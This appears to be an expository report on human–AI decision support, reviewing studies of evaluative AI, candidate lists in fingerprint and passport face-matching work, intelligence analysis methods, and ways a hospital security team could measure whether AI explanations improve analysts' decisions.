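### Evidence without a recommendation

Tim Miller, a computer scientist then at the University of Melbourne, proposes removing the recommendation altogether. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) compares two friends who give advice. Bluster always tells you what the right decision is and defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it. Miller argues that most current systems behave like Bluster, but when he asked the audience at a talk which friend they would prefer, only three of more than 100 people chose Bluster.

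Under his proposal, which he calls *evaluative AI*, the hospital's analyst might suggest that the administrator is working from his sister's flat. The system would show that the user entered the code sent to the administrator's phone, which supports her idea, and that the account has copied far more files than usual, which counts against it. She could then do the same for theft. The system could help her narrow down the hypotheses, but it would not pick one.

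Miller gives two main reasons. A recommendation makes people fixate on one answer, so they look for evidence about it and neglect the others. Recommendations also don't fit the way experts work. Studies of experienced decision-makers suggest that they use intuition to pick out a few likely explanations, then look for evidence for and against each. Explaining the system's reasoning doesn't help much with this, because the expert is trying to understand the login, not the software.

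Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea in two experiments. They measured each piece of evidence by its *weight of evidence*:

weight = log [P(evidence | hypothesis) / P(evidence | any other hypothesis)]

The weight of a piece of evidence is the logarithm of its diagnosticity ratio. A positive weight supports the hypothesis, a negative one counts against it, and zero means the evidence is irrelevant. If 90% of thieves log in from an unfamiliar address and 10% of other users do, an unfamiliar address has a weight of +2.2 for theft. If 10% of thieves can enter the phone code and 90% of other users can, entering the code has a weight of −2.2, and the two cancel out. Adding weights assumes the pieces of evidence are independent.

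Members of the public saw six facts about a house and judged whether its price was low, medium or high. One group saw the AI's answer and the evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence without the answer. The third saw the evidence for and against all three prices, also without the answer.

People who saw evidence on every hypothesis made more accurate decisions and over-relied on the AI less than people who got a recommendation, but they under-relied on it slightly more. They under-relied on it less than people who saw the evidence for the AI's answer but not the answer itself. The results support Miller's proposal, but people who saw evidence on every hypothesis could often work out the AI's answer by seeing which price had the most evidence for it. The experiment therefore shows that comparing the evidence on each price helped, but not that people did better without any guidance.

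Le and colleagues also found that people in this group drew more on the displayed evidence and less on their own background knowledge. That may help when members of the public are guessing house prices, but it could be a disadvantage at the hospital, because the analyst's main contribution is knowledge the system lacks.

*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a software tool that applies the method to images. In a demonstration, users see the evidence for and against different skin-cancer diagnoses.

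The main objection is that the method takes time and effort. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, notes that evaluative AI demands more thought and that decision-makers may prefer a recommendation because it is easier. Miller's audience preferred Prudence, but they were imagining a difficult decision rather than a queue of alerts. An analyst with two minutes and three hypotheses has 40 seconds for each. Miller accepts this limit and recommends the approach for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, when people have time to explore their options. It might suit an intelligence assessment or a planned strike, and perhaps the few alerts that could lead to a hospital server being taken offline, but not baggage screening.

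Withholding the recommendation also leads to worse decisions when the system is better than the person. On two of Cresswell's tasks, people would have done better by always accepting the model's top answer. Miller's approach is more attractive when people have information of their own, and strict lists are also most harmful in those cases.

### Letting an LLM argue each side

None of these trials used an LLM to write the hypotheses or the evidence. The models chose from fixed labels, and Le's weights came from sales records, so a feature that did not distinguish cheap houses from expensive ones would have a weight near zero. An LLM asked for evidence of theft can nearly always write a persuasive paragraph, and it can do the same for maintenance. Two fluent paragraphs may make the hypotheses look equally likely even when the logs are much stronger evidence for one.

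LLM scores are also awkward to use in a prediction set because LLMs tend to repeat the same few confidence values, as Merdjanovska and colleagues found. If most of the hospital's 99 error scores were tied, a small change in the target could add or remove a large group of hypotheses at once.

Some indirect evidence suggests that presenting both sides could help. In the 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, people relied less on an LLM's wrong answers when its explanation contradicted itself. Showing a paragraph that argues for theft beside one that argues against it might prompt the same doubt, but it might also make people doubt right answers. A fair test would compare the pair of paragraphs with a plain list of the log entries behind them.

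## Do lists of alternatives help security professionals at work?

Most participants in studies of prediction sets were members of the public looking at photographs. Security professionals have used other kinds of list for decades. Fingerprint examiners check a ranked list of possible matches, passport officers look through a set of similar faces, and intelligence agencies teach analysts to write down rival hypotheses. Researchers have tested all three with people who do these jobs. Military researchers have also tested lists and rival identifications in simulated combat.

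### Which weapon for which target?

In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) had 18 people choose which friendly unit should attack which enemy target. The software showed them a full ranked list of pairings, a short list of the best ones, a single recommendation, or relevant information with no recommendation. The researchers also varied how often the software was right.

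Correct output let people decide faster than they could by hand. When the more reliable software was wrong, accuracy fell further with all three kinds of advice than with the information alone. This was true even of the full list, which included the correct pairing. Someone in a hurry can treat the first entry in a ranked list as the recommendation. With the less reliable software, people also lost accuracy when they had only information, because that information could be wrong too.

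The Maven Smart System similarly ranks the weapons within reach of a target. But the study was a small laboratory simulation, and its participants were not serving targeting officers, who might notice a bad pairing sooner.

### An airliner mistaken for a fighter

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The crew thought the airliner was an Iranian F-14 fighter. The airliner had taken off from an airport that the military also used, and it did not answer radio warnings. Some of the crew reported that it was descending towards the ship, but the ship's recordings showed it climbing. The Vincennes fired about seven minutes after the airliner took off.

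The US Navy then paid for a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). One of its displays listed the evidence for and against a possible identification of an aircraft, and the assumptions an officer would have to make to accept it. The officer could then see the same lists for a rival identification. For Flight 655, the climb and the civilian transponder signal would have counted against "fighter". The display could have corrected the crew's mistake about the descent, because the ship's sensors measured the altitude correctly.

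Naval officers using the TADMUS displays in simulated encounters identified more of the important aircraft and ships early, and took more defensive actions against imminent threats. These results are encouraging because they come from professionals on a realistic task, but the evidence display was one of several new screens, so the tests could not isolate its effect. The increase in defensive actions also doesn't show that the displays would help officers avoid shooting down an airliner, the error that prompted the research.

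### Eight faces in eighteen seconds

To catch people applying for a second passport in a false name, software can compare an applicant's photograph with those of existing passport holders and return a candidate list of the most similar faces. An officer then decides whether any of them shows the applicant.

In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested Australian passport officers on this task. They used real passport photographs and lists of eight faces that the software had chosen from more than a million. In half the lists, they replaced one face with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to pick a face or say that the applicant was not in the list.

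| Group | People | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers who review lists as part of their job | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Someone who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50%, slightly better than the ordinary officers, but would have caught no fraud. These officers checked about 60 candidate lists a day at work. Individual officers' accuracy ranged from 20% to 85% and was unrelated to how long they had worked at the passport office.

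Officers also make errors when they have only one face to check. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), officers compared people standing in front of them with photographs on identity cards and accepted 14% of the fraudulent photographs. A candidate list makes the task harder because the software searches a huge database for people who look like the applicant. The applicant's true photograph may also be up to ten years old, so a stranger can look more like the applicant than their own photograph does.

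The specialists did better mainly because they picked fewer wrong faces. When the applicant was on the list, they were as likely as anyone else to say that he wasn't. The result does not establish that training caused the difference, because there were only seven specialists and the passport office might have attracted people with a natural talent for the job.

The lists contained a true match far more often than they would at work. White and colleagues cite an estimate that about one passport application in 400 is fraudulent. Suppose an officer finds 60% of true matches but wrongly picks a face from 40% of the lists without one. Out of 4,000 applications, she would catch 6 of the 10 frauds and wrongly flag 1,596 honest applicants. In practice, she would soon learn to answer "not there" nearly every time, so she would probably miss more frauds.

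A longer list of faces is more likely to include the true match, but the reviewer may be less likely to find it. Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018), in *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, found that lists of 100 faces led to fewer correct matches and more false ones than shorter lists. Reviewers also took longer and felt less confident. These effects appeared in both experienced and inexperienced reviewers.

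Suppose a list of eight candidates includes the true match 90% of the time, and the officer finds it in 60% of those cases. The officer then finds the match 54% of the time overall. If a list of 100 includes the match 98% of the time but the officer finds it in only 45% of those cases, the overall rate is 44%. An agency that measured only how often the list included the match would choose the longer list, even though its officers would find fewer matches.

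Heyer and colleagues also found that reviewers reached accurate answers quickly. After an unsuccessful search, they tended to guess, often wrongly. An officer who has looked at every face and recognised none should therefore be wary of choosing the closest match. A "None of these" option lets her finish the task without guessing, if her managers accept that answer.

### Telling the reviewer that two faces match

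Some systems show a single candidate and label it a match. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested whether such a label changes how people see the faces. They recruited 376 members of the public and analysed the answers of 343. Participants looked at 12 pairs of faces on paper, with no time limit, and rated each pair on a scale from "absolutely certain" they were different people to "absolutely certain" they were the same person. Some saw no label. Others saw "same person" or "different people", and the researchers told them that a computer or another human had made that decision.

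The labels shifted people's ratings by about one step on the seven-step scale. Suppose a border officer accepts any pair that she rates above "not sure". Without a label, she is not sure about a traveller and sends him for a further check. With the label "same person", she becomes "somewhat certain" that the passport photo shows him and lets him through. This saves time if the passport is his, but if it is someone else's, the label has led her to let an impostor across the border.

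The labels did not affect how well people could tell matching pairs from non-matching ones. This counts against an earlier suggestion that labels draw attention away from the faces. People seem to have examined the faces just as well but needed less evidence to agree with the label. Participants said they distrusted human identifications more than computer ones, yet the labels had a similar effect whichever source they were attributed to. Asking officers whether they trust the software may therefore be a poor way to measure how much it influences them.

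Each pair was labelled "same person" for half the people who saw labels and "different people" for the other half. The labels therefore contained no information, and participants would have done best to ignore them, though they couldn't have known this. With very accurate software, leaning towards the label would usually improve the officer's answer, but the officer's agreement would add little confirmation.

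An agency can avoid this by collecting her judgement before she sees the label and letting software combine the two. UNSW's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018) reports that researchers achieved perfect accuracy on one face-matching test by combining a single examiner's responses with the leading algorithm's, and that neither did as well alone. This suggests that people and software can make different mistakes and that a simple calculation can use those differences to improve accuracy, although it does not show that an airport could expect perfect results.

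### Planting a match in a fingerprint examiner's casework

The best evidence about the effect of list order comes from fingerprint examiners who did not know they were in an experiment. Police often search for the source of a crime-scene print with an automated fingerprint identification system (AFIS), which returns a ranked list of candidates. Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, mixed test lists into the routine work of 23 qualified examiners.

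Each examiner received 160 crime-scene prints of medium or low quality, each with a list of 10 or 20 candidates. About half the lists included the true match. The researchers put it at the top, near the top, near the bottom or at the bottom, and gave different examiners different versions of the same list. Examiners had to compare every candidate and record an identification, an exclusion or an inconclusive result. They made 55,200 comparisons in total.

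Examiners failed to identify 27.4% of the true matches. A match's position in the list made no significant difference by itself, as examiners missed 26.2% at the very top and 26.3% at the very bottom. But they spent longer on a true match when it was at the top, and quick comparisons were more often wrong. When they worked quickly, they were more likely to miss a match lower down than one at the top, and the difference shrank when they took more time. This doesn't prove that haste caused the errors, because examiners chose how long to spend on each print.

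The examiners also made 49 false identifications, mostly of the first two candidates on a list. In 37 of these cases, the examiner had identified more than one print on the same list, which suggests a misclick. The other 12 were also concentrated near the top.

Dror and Wertheim attribute the higher number of false identifications near the top of the list to position, because examiners sometimes chose a wrong print there when the true match was lower down. That is plausible but hard to establish from these lists, because AFIS puts the closest lookalikes first. Examiners would therefore make most of their false identifications near the top even if they ignored the order. In a second experiment, the researchers shuffled some of the lists. False identifications were still more common near the top overall, which is harder to explain by resemblance, but there were only 31 of them.

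In the second experiment, examiners also missed more matches when the researchers shuffled the candidates, so that a true match no longer had the rank and score AFIS had given it. Changing only the spread of the scores had no significant overall effect on missed matches. In a third experiment, where the researchers changed both order and scores, the position of the match had no significant overall effect on missed matches or comparison time. The evidence that order affects examiners is therefore mixed, and any effect on their final decisions seems to depend on how they work.

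Their laboratory required these examiners to compare every candidate, which may have reduced the effect. Some police forces let an examiner stop after finding a match, so an examiner who wrongly identifies the first candidate might never see the true match further down the list.

Showing candidates in random order would remove the influence of rank, but it would also discard useful information, because most successful AFIS searches put the true match first. An examiner with limited time has good reason to begin there. Dror and Wertheim don't recommend shuffling on this evidence. An agency could keep the order and require examiners to compare the whole list, at least when a wrong identification could put someone in prison.

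### The analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence analysts often have to write the list themselves. The *analysis of competing hypotheses* (ACH), which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA, is meant to stop them from settling on the first explanation that seems to fit. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, describe eight steps:

1. Identify all the possible hypotheses.
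2. List the significant evidence.
3. Make a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, and rate how consistent each pair is.
4. Remove evidence that doesn't help to distinguish between the hypotheses.
5. Add up the inconsistent ratings for each hypothesis. The one with the least evidence against it is the most likely.
6. Check whether the conclusion would change if a few critical items meant something else.
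7. Report the conclusions.
8. List future observations that would show whether events are following one hypothesis or another.

Ratings run from −2 for "highly inconsistent" to 2 for "highly consistent". An analyst at the hospital might fill in the table like this:

| Evidence | Theft | Administrator at his sister's flat | Unscheduled backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login from an unfamiliar address | 2 | 1 | −2 |
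| User entered the code sent to the administrator's phone | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| Account copied 2,300 files | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| **Total of the negative ratings** | **−2** | **−1** | **−3** |
| **Total of all the ratings** | **2** | **1** | **−1** |

ACH uses the first total, so under ACH the most likely explanation is that the administrator is at his sister's flat. If the analyst counted the supporting evidence as well, theft would come first. Mandel and colleagues argue that there is no good reason to ignore supporting evidence. One awkward fact seldom disproves a claim about a particular event, although a single black swan does disprove the general claim that all swans are white. In this case, the phone doesn't rule out theft, because a thief might have stolen it too.

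Adding up the ratings would not give a probability either. The word "consistent" is vague, and a rating of 2 doesn't measure how much more often thieves use unfamiliar addresses than administrators do. The table also has no place for the base rate. If the administrator works from other people's homes every week and the hospital has had one theft in ten years, the analyst should give the two explanations very different odds before weighing the evidence. Dhami et al. (2019) note that ACH can depart from Bayes' theorem when some hypotheses are much more likely than others at the start.

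ACH appears in official American and British handbooks. The American handbook calls it "highly effective" when analysts have a lot of data, but Mandel and colleagues point out that the handbook cites no evidence for this. They also describe an earlier experiment by Lehner and colleagues in which ACH reduced confirmation bias in people who were not analysts but had no effect on analysts.

### Fifty British analysts and four tribes

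Mandel and colleagues tested ACH on 50 British intelligence analysts, most of them fairly new to the job. They randomly chose half to take their scheduled ACH training first and then use the method. The other half worked however they liked and took the training afterwards.

The analysts had to judge which of four invented tribes a detained man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population. They also knew which of 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language or being under 40, the man had, and how common each was in each tribe. The researchers used Bayes' theorem to calculate the correct probabilities, assuming that the characteristics were independent within each tribe.

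| Tribe | Share of the population | Right probability for this man |
|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 8% |
| Bango | 20% | 15% |
| Conda | 30% | 46% |
| Dengo | 45% | 31% |

The analysts who used ACH were off by an average of 26 percentage points per tribe, and the others by 21. The difference was not statistically significant, so ACH may not have made their judgements worse, but there was no sign that it improved them. ACH didn't help them put the tribes in the right order either.

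The ACH group was much better at recognising which characteristics were useful. The correlation between their ratings of usefulness and the correct values was 0.68, compared with 0.17 for the other group. But within the ACH group, analysts who rated usefulness more accurately did not give more accurate probabilities. The method seems to have helped analysts assess individual pieces of evidence but not combine them.

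Most analysts also gave the four tribes probabilities that added up to far more than 100%. The average total was 177% with ACH and 154% without it. The researchers corrected this by finding the closest set of probabilities that added up to 100%. For example, answers of 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% add up to 120%, so the correction subtracts five points from each. Correcting the answers cut the average error across both groups from 23 points to 15. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts reduced it to 9 points, 61% below the original error. Averaging the answers of three analysts gave most of the benefit of averaging all 50.

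These corrections take little effort, and they helped far more than ACH did. But the original answers were so poor that almost any sensible correction would have helped. An analyst who wrote 25% for every tribe would have been off by 13.5 points, less than the average analyst after correction. An analyst who copied out each tribe's share of the population would have been off by 9.5 points, nearly as good as the average of all 50 analysts' answers. That analyst would still have ranked the tribes wrongly, because Dengo is the largest tribe but this man most likely belongs to Conda. Larger groups of analysts ranked the tribes steadily better, so their answers contained some information about the evidence.

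The experiment also did not test what is probably the most important potential benefit of ACH, which is helping analysts think of explanations they would otherwise miss. In real work, an analyst may have the wrong answer because she never thought of the right one, and writing down alternatives might help with that. In the experiment, the analysts received a complete list of four hypotheses, exact figures for every piece of evidence, and an assurance that the man was telling the truth. Defenders of ACH can reasonably point to this gap as a reason to run another experiment, but an untested benefit is a poor basis for calling the method highly effective.

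Averaging also can't remove an error that all the analysts share, or supply an explanation that none of them listed.

### How close were the tests to real work?

The studies differ in who took part and how closely the task resembled the job.

| Study | Professionals? | Realistic task? | Real operations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing units with targets | No | Simplified simulation | No |
| TADMUS displays | Yes | Yes, simulated encounters | No |
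| Candidate lists of eight faces | Yes, along with untrained people | Yes, but with far too many true matches | No |
| Lists of 100 faces | Experienced and inexperienced reviewers | Partly | No |
| Labels on pairs of faces | No | Simplified, on paper | No |
| Fingerprint lists | Yes | Yes | Test cases hidden in routine work |
| ACH and the four tribes | Yes | Invented puzzle | No |

The newest of these studies was published in 2020, before security teams could ask an LLM to list possible explanations. Face-recognition software has also improved greatly since the passport study, so true matches should now appear on candidate lists more often, but the officer still has to recognise them.

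Only the TADMUS and ACH tests compared professionals with and without the aid. The passport study shows that officers make many errors with candidate lists, but they could hardly search a million photographs without one. A fairer test would compare different lists, or a list with a single best match.

None of the tests with professionals took away the option to reject every candidate, so none measured how much that option helps them. The case for keeping it is strongest when the correct answer is often missing from the list, as it is from nearly every list at a passport office.

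The evidence about time is also indirect, because nobody randomly gave fingerprint examiners more or less time, and every passport officer had the same 18 seconds. Still, quick comparisons were less accurate in the first two fingerprint experiments, and a longer list leaves less time for each candidate. An officer with 18 seconds has just over two seconds per face if the list has eight faces, and less than a fifth of a second per face if it has 100.

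## How can an organisation test whether the reasons, scores and alternatives help?

A hospital buying an alerting tool might write into the contract that "the system shall be explainable", and the vendor could claim to meet that requirement with a SHAP chart that no analyst opens. Nobody can test the requirement because it doesn't specify who has to understand the explanation, how long they have, or what they should be able to do afterwards.

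The contract could set measurable targets instead. The numbers in this version are only illustrative.

| Property | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Source support | The cited log entries fully support at least 95% of the factual statements in an alert | Two reviewers check every statement in 100 randomly chosen alerts |
| Calibration near the threshold | For scores between 65% and 85%, the share of real alerts is within 5 points of the average score | Compare scores with confirmed outcomes |
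| List of causes | The list includes the true cause for at least 95% of all alerts and at least 95% of thefts | Compare lists with confirmed causes |
| Checking time | In at least 80% of cases, analysts correctly establish within two minutes whether the alert is real | Time analysts on past alerts with known outcomes |
| Errors when the system is wrong | Analysts accept at most 20% of wrong recommendations and reject at most 5% of right ones | Give analysts a mix of right and wrong recommendations |

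The calibration requirement covers scores around 75% because that is the analyst's threshold for isolating the server. An error that turns 70% into 80% would change her decision, but one that turns 5% into 15% wouldn't. To measure the share of alerts in this range that are real to within five percentage points, the hospital would need about 290 alerts confirmed as real or false, so it may have to accept a looser target.

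A vendor could meet the first three requirements without improving any decisions. An alert can cite its sources accurately but leave out the evidence against theft, and a list can include the true cause by naming every possible cause. Only the last requirement measures decisions directly, and it needs both limits because either one is easy to meet alone.

To account for checking time, Ndichu and colleagues propose dividing the time an investigation takes manually by the time it takes with AI. The time with AI includes waiting for the output, verifying it, switching between tasks and doing the remaining work. Suppose the wait takes 0.5 minutes, verification 3, switching 1 and the remaining work 4, for a total of 8.5 minutes. If the manual investigation takes 10 minutes, the ratio is 10/8.5, or about 1.2, so the AI saves time. But an analyst can also raise the ratio by skipping verification,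 so the hospital should consider it alongside the error rates.

### What to compare with what

To find out what each element contributes, the hospital should test analysts alone, the system alone, analysts given only the system's recommendation, and analysts given the recommendation plus one element at a time.

Suppose the hospital collects 100 past alerts for which the system recommended isolation. Eighty were thefts and 20 were false alarms. In the last column, each missed theft adds 1 and each needless isolation adds 3.

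| Who decides | Thefts isolated (of 80) | False alarms left running (of 20) | Correct (of 100) | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts alone | 58 | 14 | 72 | 40 |
| System alone | 80 | 0 | 80 | 60 |
| Analysts with a bare recommendation | 70 | 11 | 81 | 37 |
| The same, plus log entries | 71 | 13 | 84 | 30 |
| The same, plus a confidence score | 73 | 10 | 83 | 37 |
| The same, plus a list of causes | 68 | 13 | 81 | 33 |
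| The same, plus written reasons | 79 | 7 | 86 | 40 |

Written reasons raise accuracy from 81% to 86%, the highest in the table. But analysts who read them catch only 7 of the system's 20 errors, compared with 11 for analysts who see only the recommendation. Because needless isolations are so harmful, the hospital would be slightly worse off with the written reasons. Log entries improve accuracy less than written reasons do, but result in the least harm.

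The ranking also depends on how often the system is wrong. If 5% of its live recommendations are wrong and analysts behave as they did in the test, the harm per 100 recommendations is about 11 with written reasons and 16 with log entries. The hospital can do this calculation only if it recorded the two kinds of mistake separately. Analysts may also become less alert when errors are rare, so the test set shouldn't contain far more errors than they will see at work.

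Each analyst should use every display, with different alerts for each one and the order varied between analysts. Otherwise, one display might do well only because better analysts used it or because everyone used it last. The hospital should also test the final combination, since two elements that help separately may be too much to read together.

Few researchers test AI tools on real security work. Of the 87 core studies in the 2026 survey by Ndichu and colleagues, only 9 used real SOC data or a working deployment. Six of these were peer-reviewed trials involving analysts, and the survey's authors helped write four of the six. Ndichu and colleagues didn't count how many studies measured people's decisions, but they classed 55 of the 87 as tests of automation that runs without analyst feedback, so such measurements are probably uncommon.

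One exception in the survey is a randomised trial of Microsoft's Security Copilot with 149 novice analysts. Those who used the assistant were 7% more accurate. Microsoft was evaluating its own product, the trial was not blinded, and the results had not been peer reviewed. The trial also tested the assistant as a whole, so it doesn't show whether the explanations contributed.

### Counting both kinds of mistake

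Accuracy can rise because analysts accept more advice, even if they get no better at judging it. Suppose the system is right in 80% of the cases where it disagrees with the analyst. If she accepts a random half of its advice, she will be right in 50% of these cases. If she accepts a random 70%, she will be right in 62%. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* argues that researchers often conflate how much people rely on AI with how good their decisions are.

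Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, avoid this by asking people to answer before they see the advice and again afterwards. They count only the cases where the first answer differs from the AI's, because agreement might otherwise be a coincidence. They then calculate two rates:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers changed to the AI's right answer / all wrong first answers where the AI was right

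relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice / all right first answers where the AI was wrong

Suppose the analyst is wrong at first on 20 alerts that the system gets right, and she changes her answer on 12 of them, so her relative AI reliance is 60%. On another 10 alerts, she is right at first and the system is wrong. She keeps her answer on 7 of them, so her relative self-reliance is 70%.

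For a yes-or-no decision, the two rates would add up to 100% if she accepted advice at random. If she accepted 40% of it regardless of quality, for example, her rates would be 40% and 60%. Her actual total of 130% shows that she can tell good advice from bad.

Schemmer and colleagues used these measures with 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI correctly classified half of the reviews chosen for the test. Some people saw only its answer, while others also saw highlights on the words that LIME identified as influential. The highlighting raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, a borderline significant result. Relative self-reliance fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, which was not significant.

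The researchers conclude that the highlights reduced underreliance without simply making people accept more advice. However, neither group was much good at telling right advice from wrong. People without highlights adopted 29.6% of the right advice they had disagreed with and 28.1% of the wrong advice. The rates of adopting right advice and rejecting wrong advice add up to 101.5% without highlights and 108.3% with them, and a total of 100% would mean that people adopted right and wrong advice equally often. The highlights probably helped a little, but the data are also consistent with a fall of about ten points in self-reliance.

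In other experiments, explanations made people better at either accepting right advice or resisting wrong advice, but worse at the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people accepted more right advice when the explanation included examples than when it only highlighted features. However, they were less likely to keep a right answer when given wrong advice than people who saw no explanation. In *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)*, 126 people classified images, and explanations shown with confidence scores helped them resist wrong advice but made them accept less right advice.

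In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people corrected wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A vendor could truthfully advertise the overall improvement even though there was no sign that explanations helped people catch errors.

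Asking analysts to answer before they see the AI's advice changes the task, because committing to an answer can itself reduce overreliance. If the hospital's analysts normally see the advice immediately, the test should include a group that sees it at once.

A questionnaire about trust can't replace these counts. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), how much people said they relied on the AI accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they agreed with its advice.

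### Separating too much trust from misplaced trust

The two rates are based on the outcome of each decision, so rejecting advice that had a 51% chance of being right counts the same as rejecting advice that had a 99% chance. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) instead compares people with an ideal decision-maker who knows how likely the person and the AI are each to be right in each kind of case.

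Suppose the analyst and the system disagree on 100 alerts. The system is right on 90% of the 60 alerts from older servers and 25% of the 40 from new servers. The analyst accepts its advice on 50 of the alerts from older servers and 20 of those from new ones.

| Way of deciding | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Always follow the system, the better of the two | 64 |
| Ideal: follow the system on older servers only | 84 |
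| Best possible result when accepting 70 recommendations | 79 |
| The analyst's actual result | 66 |

The most that choosing case by case can add is 20 correct decisions (84 − 64), and Guo and colleagues measure losses as shares of this amount:

reliance loss = (84 − 79) / 20 = 25%

discrimination loss = (79 − 66) / 20 = 65%

Reliance loss comes from accepting too much or too little advice overall, and discrimination loss comes from accepting it in the wrong cases. Training the analyst only to trust the system less would address reliance loss, which is the smaller of the two here. She would gain more from an on-screen note that the server is new.

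When Guo and colleagues applied this method to the law school questions from the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, they found the same pattern. People accepted the AI's answers too often, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Accepting its answers to the wrong questions reduced it much more. In an earlier hotel-review experiment, the AI was so much better than people that even the ideal decision-maker gained very little from their judgement. An organisation should check how useful people's judgement is before it runs a long trial, because no explanation can help people outperform a system if they have almost nothing to add.

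The method needs a good estimate of how likely the analyst and the system are each to be right, which is hard to get because real alerts seldom repeat. The hospital would have to group similar alerts, and if the groups were too small, chance patterns would make it overestimate how well the ideal decision-maker could do. She also has to choose between the analyst's answer and the system's, so she can't pick a third option, such as disabling the account.

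### Fictional bombs in real luggage

People may be more careful in a test than during an ordinary shift. Airports avoid this problem with *threat image projection*, in which the X-ray machine inserts a recorded image of a gun, knife or bomb into the picture of a real passenger's bag. If the screener doesn't respond in time, a message says that she missed a projected image (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*). She also gets a message when she finds one.

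Real bombs are too rare for measuring how well airport screeners detect them. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that at many airports, under EU rules, a screener who detects too few fake threats projected into X-ray images must retrain and pass a test before returning to work. Screeners at the airport they studied detected 88% of the projected threats.

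Some of the fictional threats are easy to recognise as fakes. The researchers asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of these images, and 34% of them showed a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario. In some, an object seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun lay on top of a small purse, an unrealistic hiding place. These problems affected 65% of the images projected onto loose items in trays and 8% of those projected onto bags. A screener who learned to look for such flaws could score well and still miss a real bomb. However, the raters had an hour's introduction to the flaws, so screeners at work may notice fewer of them.

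A hit rate also doesn't count needless searches, so a screener who stopped every bag would get a perfect score. The standard method tests only the screener. To test the AI's advice as well, an airport could have the detection software draw its box around some projected threats and leave others unmarked. The unmarked ones would show whether screeners still look for threats when the software marks nothing.

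### Planted alerts

A SOC can plant alerts, as Dror and Wertheim did with fingerprints. The hospital would need some planted alerts that show thefts and come with sound recommendations, and others that show harmless logins and come with wrong recommendations. Its software would have to intercept the command to isolate, or the test could cut nurses off from medication orders. A supervisor who knew about the test would also have to be on duty, in case a planted alert took the analyst away from a real attack.

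Planting errors is useful because real ones accumulate slowly. If the system recommends isolation twice a week and is wrong one time in ten, the hospital will see only about ten wrong recommendations a year. Planting 20 errors gives a rough estimate of how often analysts accept wrong recommendations. If they accept four of the 20, the measured acceptance rate is 20%, but the true rate could be from about 6% to 44%.

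Planting many more attacks could also make analysts slower to respond to real ones. A SOC with 3,832 alerts a day, of which 0.01% are real attacks, has a real attack about once every two and a half days. If it planted five attacks a day, they would outnumber real ones by about 13 to 1, and analysts who knew this would have good reason to assume that any alarming alert was a test.

### Running the system silently

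The hospital can first run the system in the background for a few months, recording its recommendations, scores and lists without showing them to analysts, who work as usual. The team can then check accuracy, calibration and coverage on the hospital's own mix of alerts, knowing that the advice didn't influence any decisions. As with recalibration, the team should investigate a random sample of the alerts that analysts closed.

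A silent trial can't show how analysts would respond to the advice. It also needs a rule for emergencies. If the system reports a theft the analyst has missed, someone has to tell her, and the team should record that alert separately.

### Recording what the analyst opened

Once the system is in use, the hospital can log what appeared on the screen, which items the analyst opened and for how long, and what she decided. Rajhans, who works for the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, recommends recording which explanations analysts viewed before they acted. She found from her own logs that participants spent an average of 7.2 seconds per alert inspecting counterfactuals.

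She also logged how often people changed their initial judgement after reading an explanation. They did so in 23% of cases with the combined display and 12% with the confidence bar. Rajhans calls the reversals with the combined display "justified", but her definition includes any change of mind, for better or worse. The hospital should compare each change with the confirmed outcome.

Analysts may open a log entry without reading it, and those who know that managers count clicks may open everything. Analysts also tend to investigate difficult alerts more thoroughly, so the records could show more mistakes on alerts where they opened the evidence, even if the evidence helped. The hospital can avoid this last problem by choosing at random which alerts appear with the log entries already open, then comparing decisions on those alerts with decisions on the rest.
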